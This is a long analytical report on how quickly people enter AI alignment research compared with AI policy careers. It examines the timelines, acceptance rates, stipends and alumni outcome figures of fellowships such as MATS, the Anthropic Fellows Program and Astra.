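# How Quickly People Enter Technical Alignment Research Compared with Government Policy Careers

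## Two ways into work on AI risk, and how to time them

Most people who choose a career to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence end up in one of two kinds of work. Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The same teams also do other technical safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and career figures seldom separate the two, so the term here covers both. AI governance work deals with the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer AI. People in the field often describe research as the quick path, taking one to two years, and a career in public service as a much slower one. This comparison is hard to check because figures for the two paths rarely have the same start and end points.

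One example of a research job is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* in San Francisco at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The person in this role builds and runs machine learning experiments to understand and steer the behavior of powerful AI systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety teams, as do some universities and nonprofits such as METR, which assesses whether leading models could cause catastrophes. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists the British government's AI Security Institute among the employers.

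A technology adviser to a member of the US Congress, for example, does governance work. She writes memos on pending bills, briefs the member before a hearing with AI executives and negotiates wording with other offices. Government agencies employ people to write and enforce rules, think tanks and university centres employ people to work out what the rules should be, and campaign groups lobby for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring in the field, also counts compliance work and the drafting of internal policies at AI companies as governance work. Alignment researchers can be civil servants, and governance specialists can work for AI companies without going through government hiring. Some government posts are open only to citizens, some require a security clearance (official permission to see classified information, granted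 after a background investigation), and some require a policy or law degree.

### Several clocks for one career

The default way into research is a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term programme that trains or places people entering a field and usually lasts three to twelve months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing such research programmes in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. That is a lot compared with the number of people working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022, which 80,000 Hours estimates was only about 300. A fellow has a mentor, a research project and an income, but usually no employment contract, so it is unclear whether she has entered the field.

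The time it takes to enter the field depends on which date counts as entry. One option is the first stipend, the day a person is first paid for doing the work, as a fellow or grant holder. Another is the first job, the day an employment contract in the field begins. Programmes often report a retention share instead, which is the share of their former participants who work in the field at a later count, perhaps after two years.

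The starting point is just as unsettled. Entry time, in the strict sense, runs from a person's first application to the first stipend or the first job. An application leaves a dated record, unlike a decision to change career. But counting from the application leaves out preparation, which can be the longest part. 80,000 Hours notes that the vast majority of people who lead technical research teams have a PhD, which takes four to six years. For policy careers, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs as often required or strongly preferred for senior posts.

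Suppose a software engineer, Ruth, decides in January 2022 to move into alignment research. She studies in the evenings, first applies for a fellowship in September 2022, and is rejected. She applies again in January 2023, gets a place, and starts the fellowship that June. When it ends, she lives on a research grant for some months, then starts a job at a nonprofit in March 2024.

| Clock starts at | Time to first stipend (June 2023) | Time to first job (March 2024) |
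|---|---|---|
| Decision to change career (January 2022) | 17 months | 26 months |
| First application (September 2022) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Successful application (January 2023) | 5 months | 14 months |

Ruth is invented, but nothing in her story is unusual, and she could truthfully say that getting into the field took either five months or more than two years. Three of the six figures fall between one and two years. An alumni survey in December 2023, when she was living on her grant, might have counted her as working in the field or as still looking, depending on the form.

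Measuring the two paths to different end points can make one look faster when both take the same time. Suppose Ruth's brother begins applying to federal agencies in the same month as her first application and starts a job at one in March 2024, on the same day she starts at the nonprofit. He has had no fellowship, so his only end point is that first job, 18 months after he began applying. If Ruth's end point is her first stipend instead, research looks twice as fast. Governance also has fellowships (*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 within the AI safety community), so a fair comparison can use either the first stipend or the first job, as long as it uses the same one for both paths.

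### What the available figures leave out

Most career figures come from the organisations that run fellowships and courses, which follow up the people they admitted. MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. It chooses people with strong research and engineering records, some of whom would have found work quickly anyway. Because of this selection bias, the careers of those 120 are poor evidence about the other 2,080 or so applicants.

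Selection also makes measured entry times shorter. If a fellowship admits someone on their third attempt, its records count the time from the third application. Repeat attempts are common enough that MATS has compared returning applicants with first-timers, and the returners do better, mostly by clearing the early stages. People who never get in have no entry time, so averages leave them out. If ten people start applying on the same day, and five get jobs after one year while the other five are still trying after three, the average entry time among those with jobs is one year. The average for all ten would be two years if the other five got jobs immediately, and longer otherwise.

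Even among the people a programme admitted, those who are doing well are more likely to answer its survey. Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 50 reply. If 45 of those 50 work in the field, the programme can report 90%. If only 20 of the other 50 do, the true share is 65%. MATS (2026) describes its survey of former fellows as opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni", and treats the results as an upper bound. For fellowship alumni in general, a figure of around 80% circulates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* considers the real share unlikely to be much higher and says it could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

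BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, avoided much of the problem when it followed up its 2022 alignment course. It searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for all 342 people it had offered a place, and added a survey in January 2024. It found 123 in roughly full-time AI safety work, up from 18 at the start. That is 36% of everyone admitted (BlueDot prints 37%), less than half the usual fellowship figure. Response bias doesn't explain the whole gap. BlueDot had only 450 applicants for those 342 places, so it was hardly selecting for people about to start a research career. Searching public profiles also undercounts, because it misses people who leave no trace online.

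Neither method measures how long people take to find work. BlueDot's 123 would include both a person who found work three weeks after the course and one who started the week before the count, so the same 36% could reflect a typical wait of two months or of twenty. Someone who got a job at once and left after a year would count as a failure. A retention share can show whether people stay, but not how quickly they arrived.

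### Where "one to two years" comes from

The idea that an able person can get into alignment research quickly goes back at least to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for software engineers. The guide estimates that someone who knows the basics needs at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to implement and debug machine learning algorithms, which is five weeks full time or twenty weeks at ten hours a week.

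The guide's case study is Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. He and a housemate then spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. They read 20 to 30 papers and reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms. Ziegler interviewed and joined the safety team as an engineer.

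The 200 hours are a minimum for study alone and don't include time for applications, interviews or rejections. They also apply to people who already have a technical degree or comparable experience and could pass a software engineering interview at Google. Ziegler had already spent years becoming a good engineer before his six weeks began.

In its later guide to technical research, 80,000 Hours gives a wide range of times. Exceptionally talented people have moved over from other quantitative fields "sometimes in less than a year", while others may need "possibly several years" to build up their skills first. The guide uses the phrase "a year or two" for the time a person may have to spend as a research assistant before a machine learning PhD programme will take them, and the PhD then takes another four to six years. The closest match to the familiar claim comes from internet forums, where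 people making the change commonly estimate a year or more of study and job hunting. They base their estimates on personal experience and other people's guides.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the time between a first application and a job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives acceptance rates (the share of applicants who are offered a place) and retention shares, but not this figure. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former fellows, lists the share still in the field after one, two and three years among the questions that others could answer with its data. The estimate of one to two years is therefore a rule of thumb, believable for people who already have most of the skills but untested for applicants in general. The little evidence from employers is not encouraging for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a tally of 69 openings from AI safety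 organisations' own hiring systems, found a stated minimum of experience in only 11 of them, with a median of four years. Eleven adverts are too few to settle anything, but an estimate that starts at the first application leaves out any earlier years of work.

The claim that policy careers are slow to enter is also less firm than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarises the views of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, advises people aiming at AI policy roles that one to three years of general policy experience is "plenty". Several of the leaders thought that talent, or one to three years building relevant skills, could be enough to get hired after a short course or fellowship on AI. They made an exception for technical research, which is supposed to be the quicker path.

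Those years need not be spent in government, as 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* also counts time in a think tank, on a campaign or at a policy nonprofit. The one to three years of experience and the one to two years of entry time can't be subtracted from each other, because the first is a qualification and the second is a wait. The 38 leaders were also speaking mostly for their own organisations, which hire differently from federal agencies.

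The US government measures how many days it takes to hire someone, a figure it calls time-to-hire. The slower path therefore has official data, whereas people entering technical alignment research, the quicker path, rely on advice about timing. But time-to-hire covers a single vacancy, so it leaves out the months an applicant spent applying for earlier posts that went to someone else.

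## MATS: from application to a research job

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a nonprofit that has run research fellowships since late 2021. It has 527 alumni, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, its announcement for the latest completed round of applications. MATS publishes a calendar for every round, so most steps between a first application and a research job have dates. It used to run a winter and a summer round each year, and added an autumn round in 2026. The autumn fellows started on 28 September, so as of early October only earlier cohorts can show what happens to people after they finish.

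One of the autumn fellows described the process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (11.0 is the autumn 2026 round). The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science at the University of Virginia in three years, was spending the summer as a software engineering intern, and had a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The applicant's CV listed no machine learning experience, but it included three papers as first or joint first author, one on automated planning and two in mathematics. The Astra Fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship had already rejected the applicant.

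### Seven weeks from deadline to offer

Applications for the autumn round closed on 7 June 2026. The first form asks for a CV, two essays and the names of references, and took the applicant about two hours. Applicants also choose one or more research tracks. The autumn round had seven: empirical work, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and the founding of new organisations. This applicant chose empirical and theory. Most MATS fellows do technical work, but some do governance research.

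A week later, MATS moved the applicant on to the second stage and allowed about a week to complete it. MATS wrote to the references, and the applicant took two tests of about an hour and a half each. The first was a coding test on writing checks for the output of language models. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores others had posted online. In the other test, the applicant read about an imaginary AI-related problem, then had to suggest possible explanations and an order in which to investigate them.

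The applicant also chose mentors that week, which took most of the time. Each track contains several streams, which are groups of fellows under one or more mentors who share a research agenda. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares choosing mentors to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants can apply to any number of streams, and this one applied to nine, answering 14 questions in about 4,500 words over 20 to 25 hours. Most of the questions called for a research idea. MATS forbids applicants to write any of this with a language model unless a particular form allows it.

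Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant. After several weeks without news, the OpenAI safety team's stream invited the applicant to a single 25-minute interview, with a short presentation on a paper sent the day before and a discussion of research interests. The applicant prepared for about ten hours. The applicant believes the main reason for the invitation was the essay for this stream, which set out which models to run and how each result would change the next step. The offer came within a few days of the interview. MATS had scheduled offers for late July, about seven weeks after the deadline.

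MATS also wanted an answer within days. The applicant, who had applied to MATS as a faster way into the field than a master's degree, gave up the master's place and cancelled a lease in Pittsburgh. The application had taken 35 to 40 hours, and the applicant thinks 24 would have been enough with fewer streams.

Other applicants go through more interviews. In summer 2024 one applicant interviewed with twelve mentors and received offers from five, which was unusual even then. If several streams want the same person, MATS now matches the streams' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams and sends one offer. Some mentors also run a longer trial. For summer 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took applications until 23 December 2025, announced decisions around 12 January, and put about 32 people through five weeks of online work in February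 and March. About eight went on to the full programme, which began on 1 June, more than five months after his deadline.

### One offer for every 17 applicants

Getting in this fast is the exception, because most applicants don't get in. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 (the first round open to everyone), 4.3% in summer 2025, and 5.7% in summer 2026. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how far the other 2026 applicants got.

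| Stage, summer 2026 | People left | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and removed only people who clearly fell below the minimum. The biggest cut came next, when MATS scored the remaining applications, again with a language model applying written criteria. On the empirical track, which more than three quarters of applicants ticked, the formula was:

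score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, which made up only 7% of the total score. MATS multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's research was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Someone with an excellent record in an unrelated science could therefore lose up to a fifth of the total score.

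MATS tells applicants that they don't need prior experience in machine learning or AI safety, and the autumn applicant's CV supports this. Some record of research seems much harder to do without. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, introduced an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, by saying that some tangible research output is practically a requirement. MATS sponsors the podcast and Labenz has donated to MATS, so he had little reason to exaggerate how hard the program is to get into.

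Applicants who selected the policy and strategy track were less likely to receive an offer than those who selected the empirical track. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had selected the empirical track. The policy and strategy track had 445 applicants, and 17 of them received offers (3.8%, compared with 6.4% for empirical). People could select several tracks, so some of those 17 may have got in through a technical stream.

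Selection is also partly luck. According to MATS's applicant records for three earlier cohorts, everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a timed programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of those admitted. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because applicants with very low scores were unlikely to be admitted and rated. Still, if the process can't separate people near the threshold very well, some good candidates will miss out and have to try again.

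About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the returners and 6.2% of the first-timers. The relative gap narrows after the early stages, but among people who reached the mentors on the empirical track, streams still ranked 25.9% of returners and 14.6% of first-timers.

Of the 188 ranked applicants who had answered the question, 86 had applied in an earlier round, so nearly half of the people who got a place or came close had begun trying to enter at least one round earlier. The extra round each year shortens the wait after a failed attempt. A person who missed out in July 2026 could apply again by 6 September. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists offers for that round in early to mid-November and a start date of 19 January 2027. If the second attempt succeeded, the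 first stipend would come about seven and a half months after the June deadline for the first attempt.

### Ten weeks of pay, then up to a year more

The autumn programme lasts ten weeks and ends on 4 December. The winter and summer programmes last twelve weeks. Fellows work full time, mostly in Berkeley and some in London, on a research project agreed with a mentor. They meet the mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps them plan and get stuck projects moving. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

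In the MATS stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows try them out for about a week, and each fellow has a project and a main mentor from the second week. The program lasts ten weeks, which leaves little time to switch projects, and MATS expects many projects to continue afterwards.

MATS pays fellows from the start of the programme. Autumn fellows receive $5,000 a month, or about $11,500 over the ten weeks, and MATS also covers housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month of computing. Winter 2027 fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over twelve weeks, which is almost 40% more per week. About half of the fellows come from outside the United States. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for those who need one to work in Berkeley, and people of any nationality aged 18 or over can apply.

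The autumn applicant received their first stipend just under four months after the application deadline. The gap was just over three months for winter 2026, from 2 October to 5 January, according to an earlier edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It was about four and a half months for summer 2026 and will be the same for winter 2027.

Fellows can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months at a higher stipend of $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), reviewers judge the project documents without knowing whose they are. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for an extension, and about 75% of all fellows continue (75 of 98 after summer 2025). The autumn announcement misreported the acceptance rate as "over 80% of fellows", which is too high because some fellows never apply.

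Extensions start about two weeks after the main programme. For someone in the autumn cohort who applied on the last possible day, the dates are:

| Step | Date | Time since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 7 June 2026 | – |
| Offer | late July 2026 | about 7 weeks |
| First stipend | 28 September 2026 | just under 4 months |
| Main programme ends | 4 December 2026 | 6 months |
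| Six-month extension ends | about mid-June 2027 | 12 months |
| Twelve-month extension ends | about mid-December 2027 | 18 months |

The common estimate of one to two years fits these dates well if it means the time to a first job for someone who is accepted on their first application, takes the extension and finds work soon after. A fellow who goes straight from the main programme to an employer could start after six or seven months. One who takes a full year's extension and then searches for five months would need almost two years.

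The extension has also grown, from four months in 2024 to the four to six months MATS offered for winter 2026. A longer extension helps the research and the fellow's income. It doesn't change when fellows receive their first stipend, but those who stay to the end start their first job later.

### The job search

A small follow-up of the winter 2024 cohort comes closest to measuring the wait between MATS and a first job. MATS took 36 of its fellows into a four-month extension that ended on 25 July 2024, and surveyed or interviewed 18 of them about five months later.

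Eleven of the 18 were working full time on AI safety, another four were doing some safety work, and the other three had no paid work. Few of the 18, however, had jobs at safety organisations. Six were doing independent research and four were in PhD programmes. MATS gives two different figures for people at established organisations, which work out to one person and three people. This was about a year after the main programme started, and longer after they applied.

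Most fellows who answered an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, had wanted to join an existing safety organisation. The follow-up found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so, though one person got a non-safety technical job at such a company. At least 60% of respondents to the earlier survey worried about their technical readiness, and some pointed to adverts from top AI companies that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Others mentioned visas, the small number of openings, or the difficulty of living from grant to grant. MATS treated the three people without work as a partial failure of its support, and intended to provide more career coaching and backup plans.

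Eighteen people are too few for firm percentages, and the half who didn't take part may have done better or worse. The job market has also changed since December 2024. About three quarters had published their work in some form, but the follow-up shows that a fellow can finish both phases, publish and still have no employment contract five months later.

MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation working on AI safety, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who came to MATS with no academic background, first worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and then co-founded the company PRISM Eval. Contracting like this is paid work in the field, but it's debatable whether it counts as a first job.

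### How many alumni work in the field

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its cohorts up to summer 2023 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were in alignment work, but this includes the 29% (21 people) who were researching alignment independently rather than in a job. The other 49% (35 people) were working or interning on alignment.

An independent researcher may live on a grant, as the hypothetical engineer Ruth did for some months, or on savings or income from an unrelated job. If entry means getting a first job, the survey supports a figure of at most 49%, which includes interns.

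About 85 people didn't reply. The true share of all alumni working on alignment was therefore between 36%, if none of them did, and 90%, if all of them did. Given the usual response bias, it was probably below the 78% among respondents. Like BlueDot's count, the survey didn't record when people had started.

Since autumn 2025, MATS has said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety or security. This is close to the 78%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the newer one covers more cohorts and also counts security work. MATS has not given the number of alumni it traced or said whether the 80% includes independent researchers. *Applying to MATS* applies the figure to all alumni, without the 2025 cutoff, which would include people who were still on MATS's own extension stipends.

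In autumn 2025, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at AI companies, nonprofits and a government body, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. That is about 44% of the little over 450 people it had trained by then, close to the 49% in the 2024 survey, although the list is open-ended and may leave out smaller employers. Some people in the field think MATS steers too many of its fellows towards AI companies.

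The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, was answered by 123 alumni. The only public analysis of it has no named author, but the author very probably worked for or with MATS, because the analysis uses MATS's internal records, makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 selection, and belongs to the same set as the applicant figures above. The analysis measures outcomes by alumni's yes-or-no answers about themselves and counts a missing answer as a no.

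The results by cohort, which cover 106 of the respondents, are hard to believe. Added up, they put 101 of the 106 at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a "frontier lab", so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. "Frontier lab" normally means a company that builds the most advanced models, but the analysis doesn't explain what it counted. All 18 respondents in the most recent cohort were supposedly at a frontier lab, yet they had only just gone on to an extension after the summer 2025 programme and were probably still fellows. The column may count fellows whose mentors work at such companies. The written summary also gives a lower range for AI safety employers, 50% to 80% or more, than the cohort figures do. Until someone explains these differences, readers can't use the survey to tell how many alumni have jobs or where.

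When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 32 respondents credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The summary lists contacts and CVs first, although skills received the most votes. CVs, contacts and references together received 75 votes, more than twice as many as skills, but one person could have chosen all three.

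Those three benefits can take effect much faster than learning to do research. A mentor at an AI company who has watched someone work for ten weeks can tell a colleague whether to hire that person. One member of the 2024 extension group thought being hired by a safety organisation "probably only happened because of MATS". References also matter when people apply to MATS. In its selection data, references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly associated with success, so applicants who already know someone in the field start with an advantage.

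Alumni can't really know what would have happened without the fellowship. The autumn applicant would have started a master's in machine learning and might have reached a safety team a year or two later. Following the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would be a much better test of how much time MATS saves. Mentors thought well enough of them to rank them, so researchers could compare their jobs in 2028 with those of the people who got offers.

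## The Anthropic Fellows Program: a trial period that can end in a job offer

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic pays people from outside the company to do full-time research with its staff for four months, then offers some of them jobs. The mentors are Anthropic researchers, so the company can see how fellows work before deciding whether to hire them. A MATS mentor can recommend a fellow to an employer, but that employer may never have seen the fellow work.

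Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, but they do need to be fluent in Python, the main programming language of machine learning, and free for four months. In an advert posted in May, Anthropic (2026) also looks for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics or physics. The company's ordinary jobs don't formally require a PhD either, only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so the fellowship's open rules mainly help people with no research record, though they still compete against people who have one. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, notes that relevant experience improves an applicant's chances.

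The selection process starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. For the summer 2026 cohort, Anthropic left the applications and interviews to Constellation, which runs an AI safety research centre in Berkeley.

### From a dozen fellows to more than 200

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. The pilot formalized the company's existing work with outside collaborators. Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and several of its staff had started out that way.

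Fellows in the pilot were not employees. Anthropic offered them $2,100 a week, about $10,000 a month each for computing and other research costs, and weekly meetings with a mentor. It wanted every fellow to finish a paper as first or joint first author. Applications closed on 20 January 2025, and fellows were due to start in mid-March, about eight weeks later.

A second round closed on 17 August 2025, with start dates between October and January, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025). Anthropic now runs several four-month cohorts a year, and more than 200 people have taken part. The stipend rose to $3,850 a week, and a job-board copy of Anthropic's advert for the January 2027 cohort lists $4,615, almost three times what MATS will pay that winter. Applications for that cohort close on 18 October 2026.

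The program has also widened beyond safety. By May 2026 it had five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. A fellow who works on making training run faster has the same title as one who works on alignment, but hasn't entered technical alignment research as defined here. The economics and policy workstream is a way into AI governance work. Its mentors include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and its possible projects include measuring AI's effects on jobs and finding early warning signs that AI systems are accelerating their own development. Policy research experience is preferred but not required.

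Two newer Anthropic fellowships do require credentials. STEM Fellows need a PhD and several years of experience, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who come from fields such as philosophy, economics and law, need a PhD (finished or in progress) or equivalent research experience. Both groups will work on four-month contracts worth $100,000 to $167,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. They will test and improve how well Claude models reason in their disciplines, which mostly serves to make the models more capable.

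### Why four months of work can stand in for a degree

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas at the start, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Fellows mostly work with openly available models and public interfaces, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic lists subliminal learning, a project by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, among past results. The researchers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the data never mentioned owls. This happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

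A fellowship project shows whether a person can pick a good experiment, notice that a result is wrong and change course. An employer can learn some of this from a PhD and a little from an interview of an hour or so. In four months at 40 hours a week, a fellow spends almost 700 hours on Anthropic's own research questions, alongside people who might become her colleagues, so her mentor has much less need of a degree as evidence. At MATS, applications were only weakly linked to mentors' later ratings, which also suggests that mentors learn things from working with someone that an application doesn't show.

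A trial also makes it easier for Anthropic to take a chance on, say, a physicist who has never trained a neural network. If the fellow disappoints, the fellowship ends on its planned date and Anthropic doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

The trial is expensive, however, and few nonprofits could afford to hire this way. Rumage puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 per fellow over four months, and computing can add up to $60,000 more. A cohort of 20 would cost about $2.5 million before counting the mentors' time. If seven of the 20 joined the company, that would be roughly $360,000 per recruit, although Anthropic also gets the fellows' research.

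The trial doesn't cover all of a staff researcher's work. Fellows use outside tools, so mentors don't see how they would cope with Anthropic's internal code and models. Fellows have also already passed tests and interviews, so the trial supplements those checks. Anthropic hasn't published any comparison of former fellows with other recruits once they are in the job. The trial plausibly picks better researchers than degrees and interviews do, but there is no public evidence for this.

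### Between five and ten offers in a cohort of 20

Anthropic's published figures for how many fellows it hires look inconsistent, mainly because some count job offers and others count people who took a job.

| Published | Share of fellows | What it counts | In a cohort of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | over 40% | First cohort, joined Anthropic full time | more than 8 join |
| Adverts with a January 2026 deadline | over 40% | "Previous cohorts", received a full-time offer | more than 8 offers |
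| May 2026 | 25–50% | Previous cohorts, received a full-time offer | 5 to 10 offers |
| Current announcement | over 35% | Past cohorts, joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety | more than 7 join |

The first two figures almost certainly describe the same people. The second round of fellows started only between October 2025 and January 2026, so "previous cohorts" can hardly have included anyone outside the pilot. If over 40% of the pilot's fellows joined, at least that many had offers, so either nearly everyone with an offer accepted or the share with offers was well above 40%. If Anthropic filled the 10 to 15 places it had planned for the pilot, over 40% means about five to seven people, and one more or one fewer would have moved the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

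Anthropic doesn't explain the range of 25% to 50%. It most likely runs from the lowest cohort to the highest, which would mean at least one later cohort did much worse than the pilot. The current figure of over 35% covers every past cohort and fits inside that range. People can't join without an offer, so if both figures cover the same cohorts, the overall share of offers must also be over 35%. A cohort of 20 would probably produce seven or eight recruits and perhaps a couple of people who turn down an offer, while about half would get no offer.

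These figures don't have the response bias of an alumni survey, because a company knows whom it has hired. Anthropic knows less about the other 12 or 13, and says only that it has supported "many more" fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere. The share of the 20 who end up working in AI safety could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 100%. Readers also can't work out the total number of recruits from the 200 fellows, because the 200 appears to include people still in the program.

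The research record has also slipped, though by less than it first appears. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, while over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. But the first figure counts papers produced and the second counts published work, and recent fellows have had less time to do either.

### How soon the job can start

The cohort that began on 20 July 2026 had a final deadline of 3 May. Someone who applied on the deadline got their first stipend 11 weeks later and will finish in late November, under seven months after applying. But Anthropic also takes applications on a rolling basis, and it had earlier set a single deadline of 12 January for both its May and July cohorts, so a July fellow who applied in January waited six months to start.

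Applications for the pilot opened in December 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*, Anthropic announced on 11 December 2025 that over 40% of the fellows had joined the company full time. Those fellows went from application to first job in about a year at most, including six months in the program. They are a handful of successful applicants to one employer, and the year excludes any time they spent on earlier unsuccessful applications. Still, their experience shows that some people do enter the field at the quick end of the one-to-two-year estimate.

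Many people are ineligible because fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and must live there during the program. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many full-time staff. A talented engineer in India may therefore find it easier to get a visa as an employee than as a fellow, even though the fellowship is supposed to be the easier way in. MATS does arrange visas.

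The program also has few places, with the 200 or more fellows spread over about a year and a half. Anthropic doesn't publish how many people applied, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Many fellows have to leave a job or interrupt a degree for four months, and on the company's own figures between half and three quarters of a cohort don't get an offer. Some can extend their fellowship, but they still have no guarantee of an offer afterward.

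### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April 2026. Like Anthropic, it puts research ability above credentials, provides mentors and computing, and expects a substantial result such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. It accepts people from social science and privacy as well as computer science. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so mentors there will also see them do only part of what a job involves. The announcement doesn't mention job offers. The first fellows started on 14 September, and outcomes won't be known until some time after they finish in February 2027.

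Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship, which places people with mentors from many organisations. It also provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows and handled that program's applications. Applications for the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships and for Astra's strategy and governance stream all closed on 3 May 2026.

| Program | Start | Wait from deadline to first stipend | Deadline to end of program |
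|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 20 July 2026 | 11 weeks | about 6½ months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 | 19 weeks | about 9 months |
| Astra, strategy and governance | September 2026 | 4 to 5 months | 9 to 10 months |

Astra pays $8,400 a month. Its technical fellows need strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, slightly more than Anthropic requires. Applicants go through an initial screening, a coding test and reference check, work tests, and an interview. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages applicants to include a reference from someone in Constellation's network where possible. Unlike Anthropic, Constellation supports several kinds of visa, including the J-1.

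Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship* now work full time in AI safety, at employers such as Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. This is more than twice Anthropic's 35%, but Astra's figure includes jobs with any employer, while Anthropic's includes only its own hires. Constellation doesn't give the cohort's size or the date of the count.

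Astra can also work as a trial, and Constellation expects many fellows to join the organisations that host them. Michael Chen worked with METR as a fellow and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, later joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Two other fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, went on to co-found the AI Futures Project, where they continued work on the scenario that became *AI 2027*.

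However, Constellation says that candidates from established AI safety programs often lack the level of strategic thinking and initiative that the organisations it hosts require for full-time jobs. Constellation had a reason to stress this shortage, because it was advertising a new Astra stream meant to teach those skills. But it also works alongside the people who reject these candidates, and it was criticising the kind of program it runs itself.

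## Applicants who are turned down, and those who take several fellowships

MATS, Anthropic and Constellation reject most applicants to their fellowships, and their calendars cover only the people they accept. A rejected applicant can wait for the next round, try a less famous programme or take a course first, and each of these adds months to their entry time.

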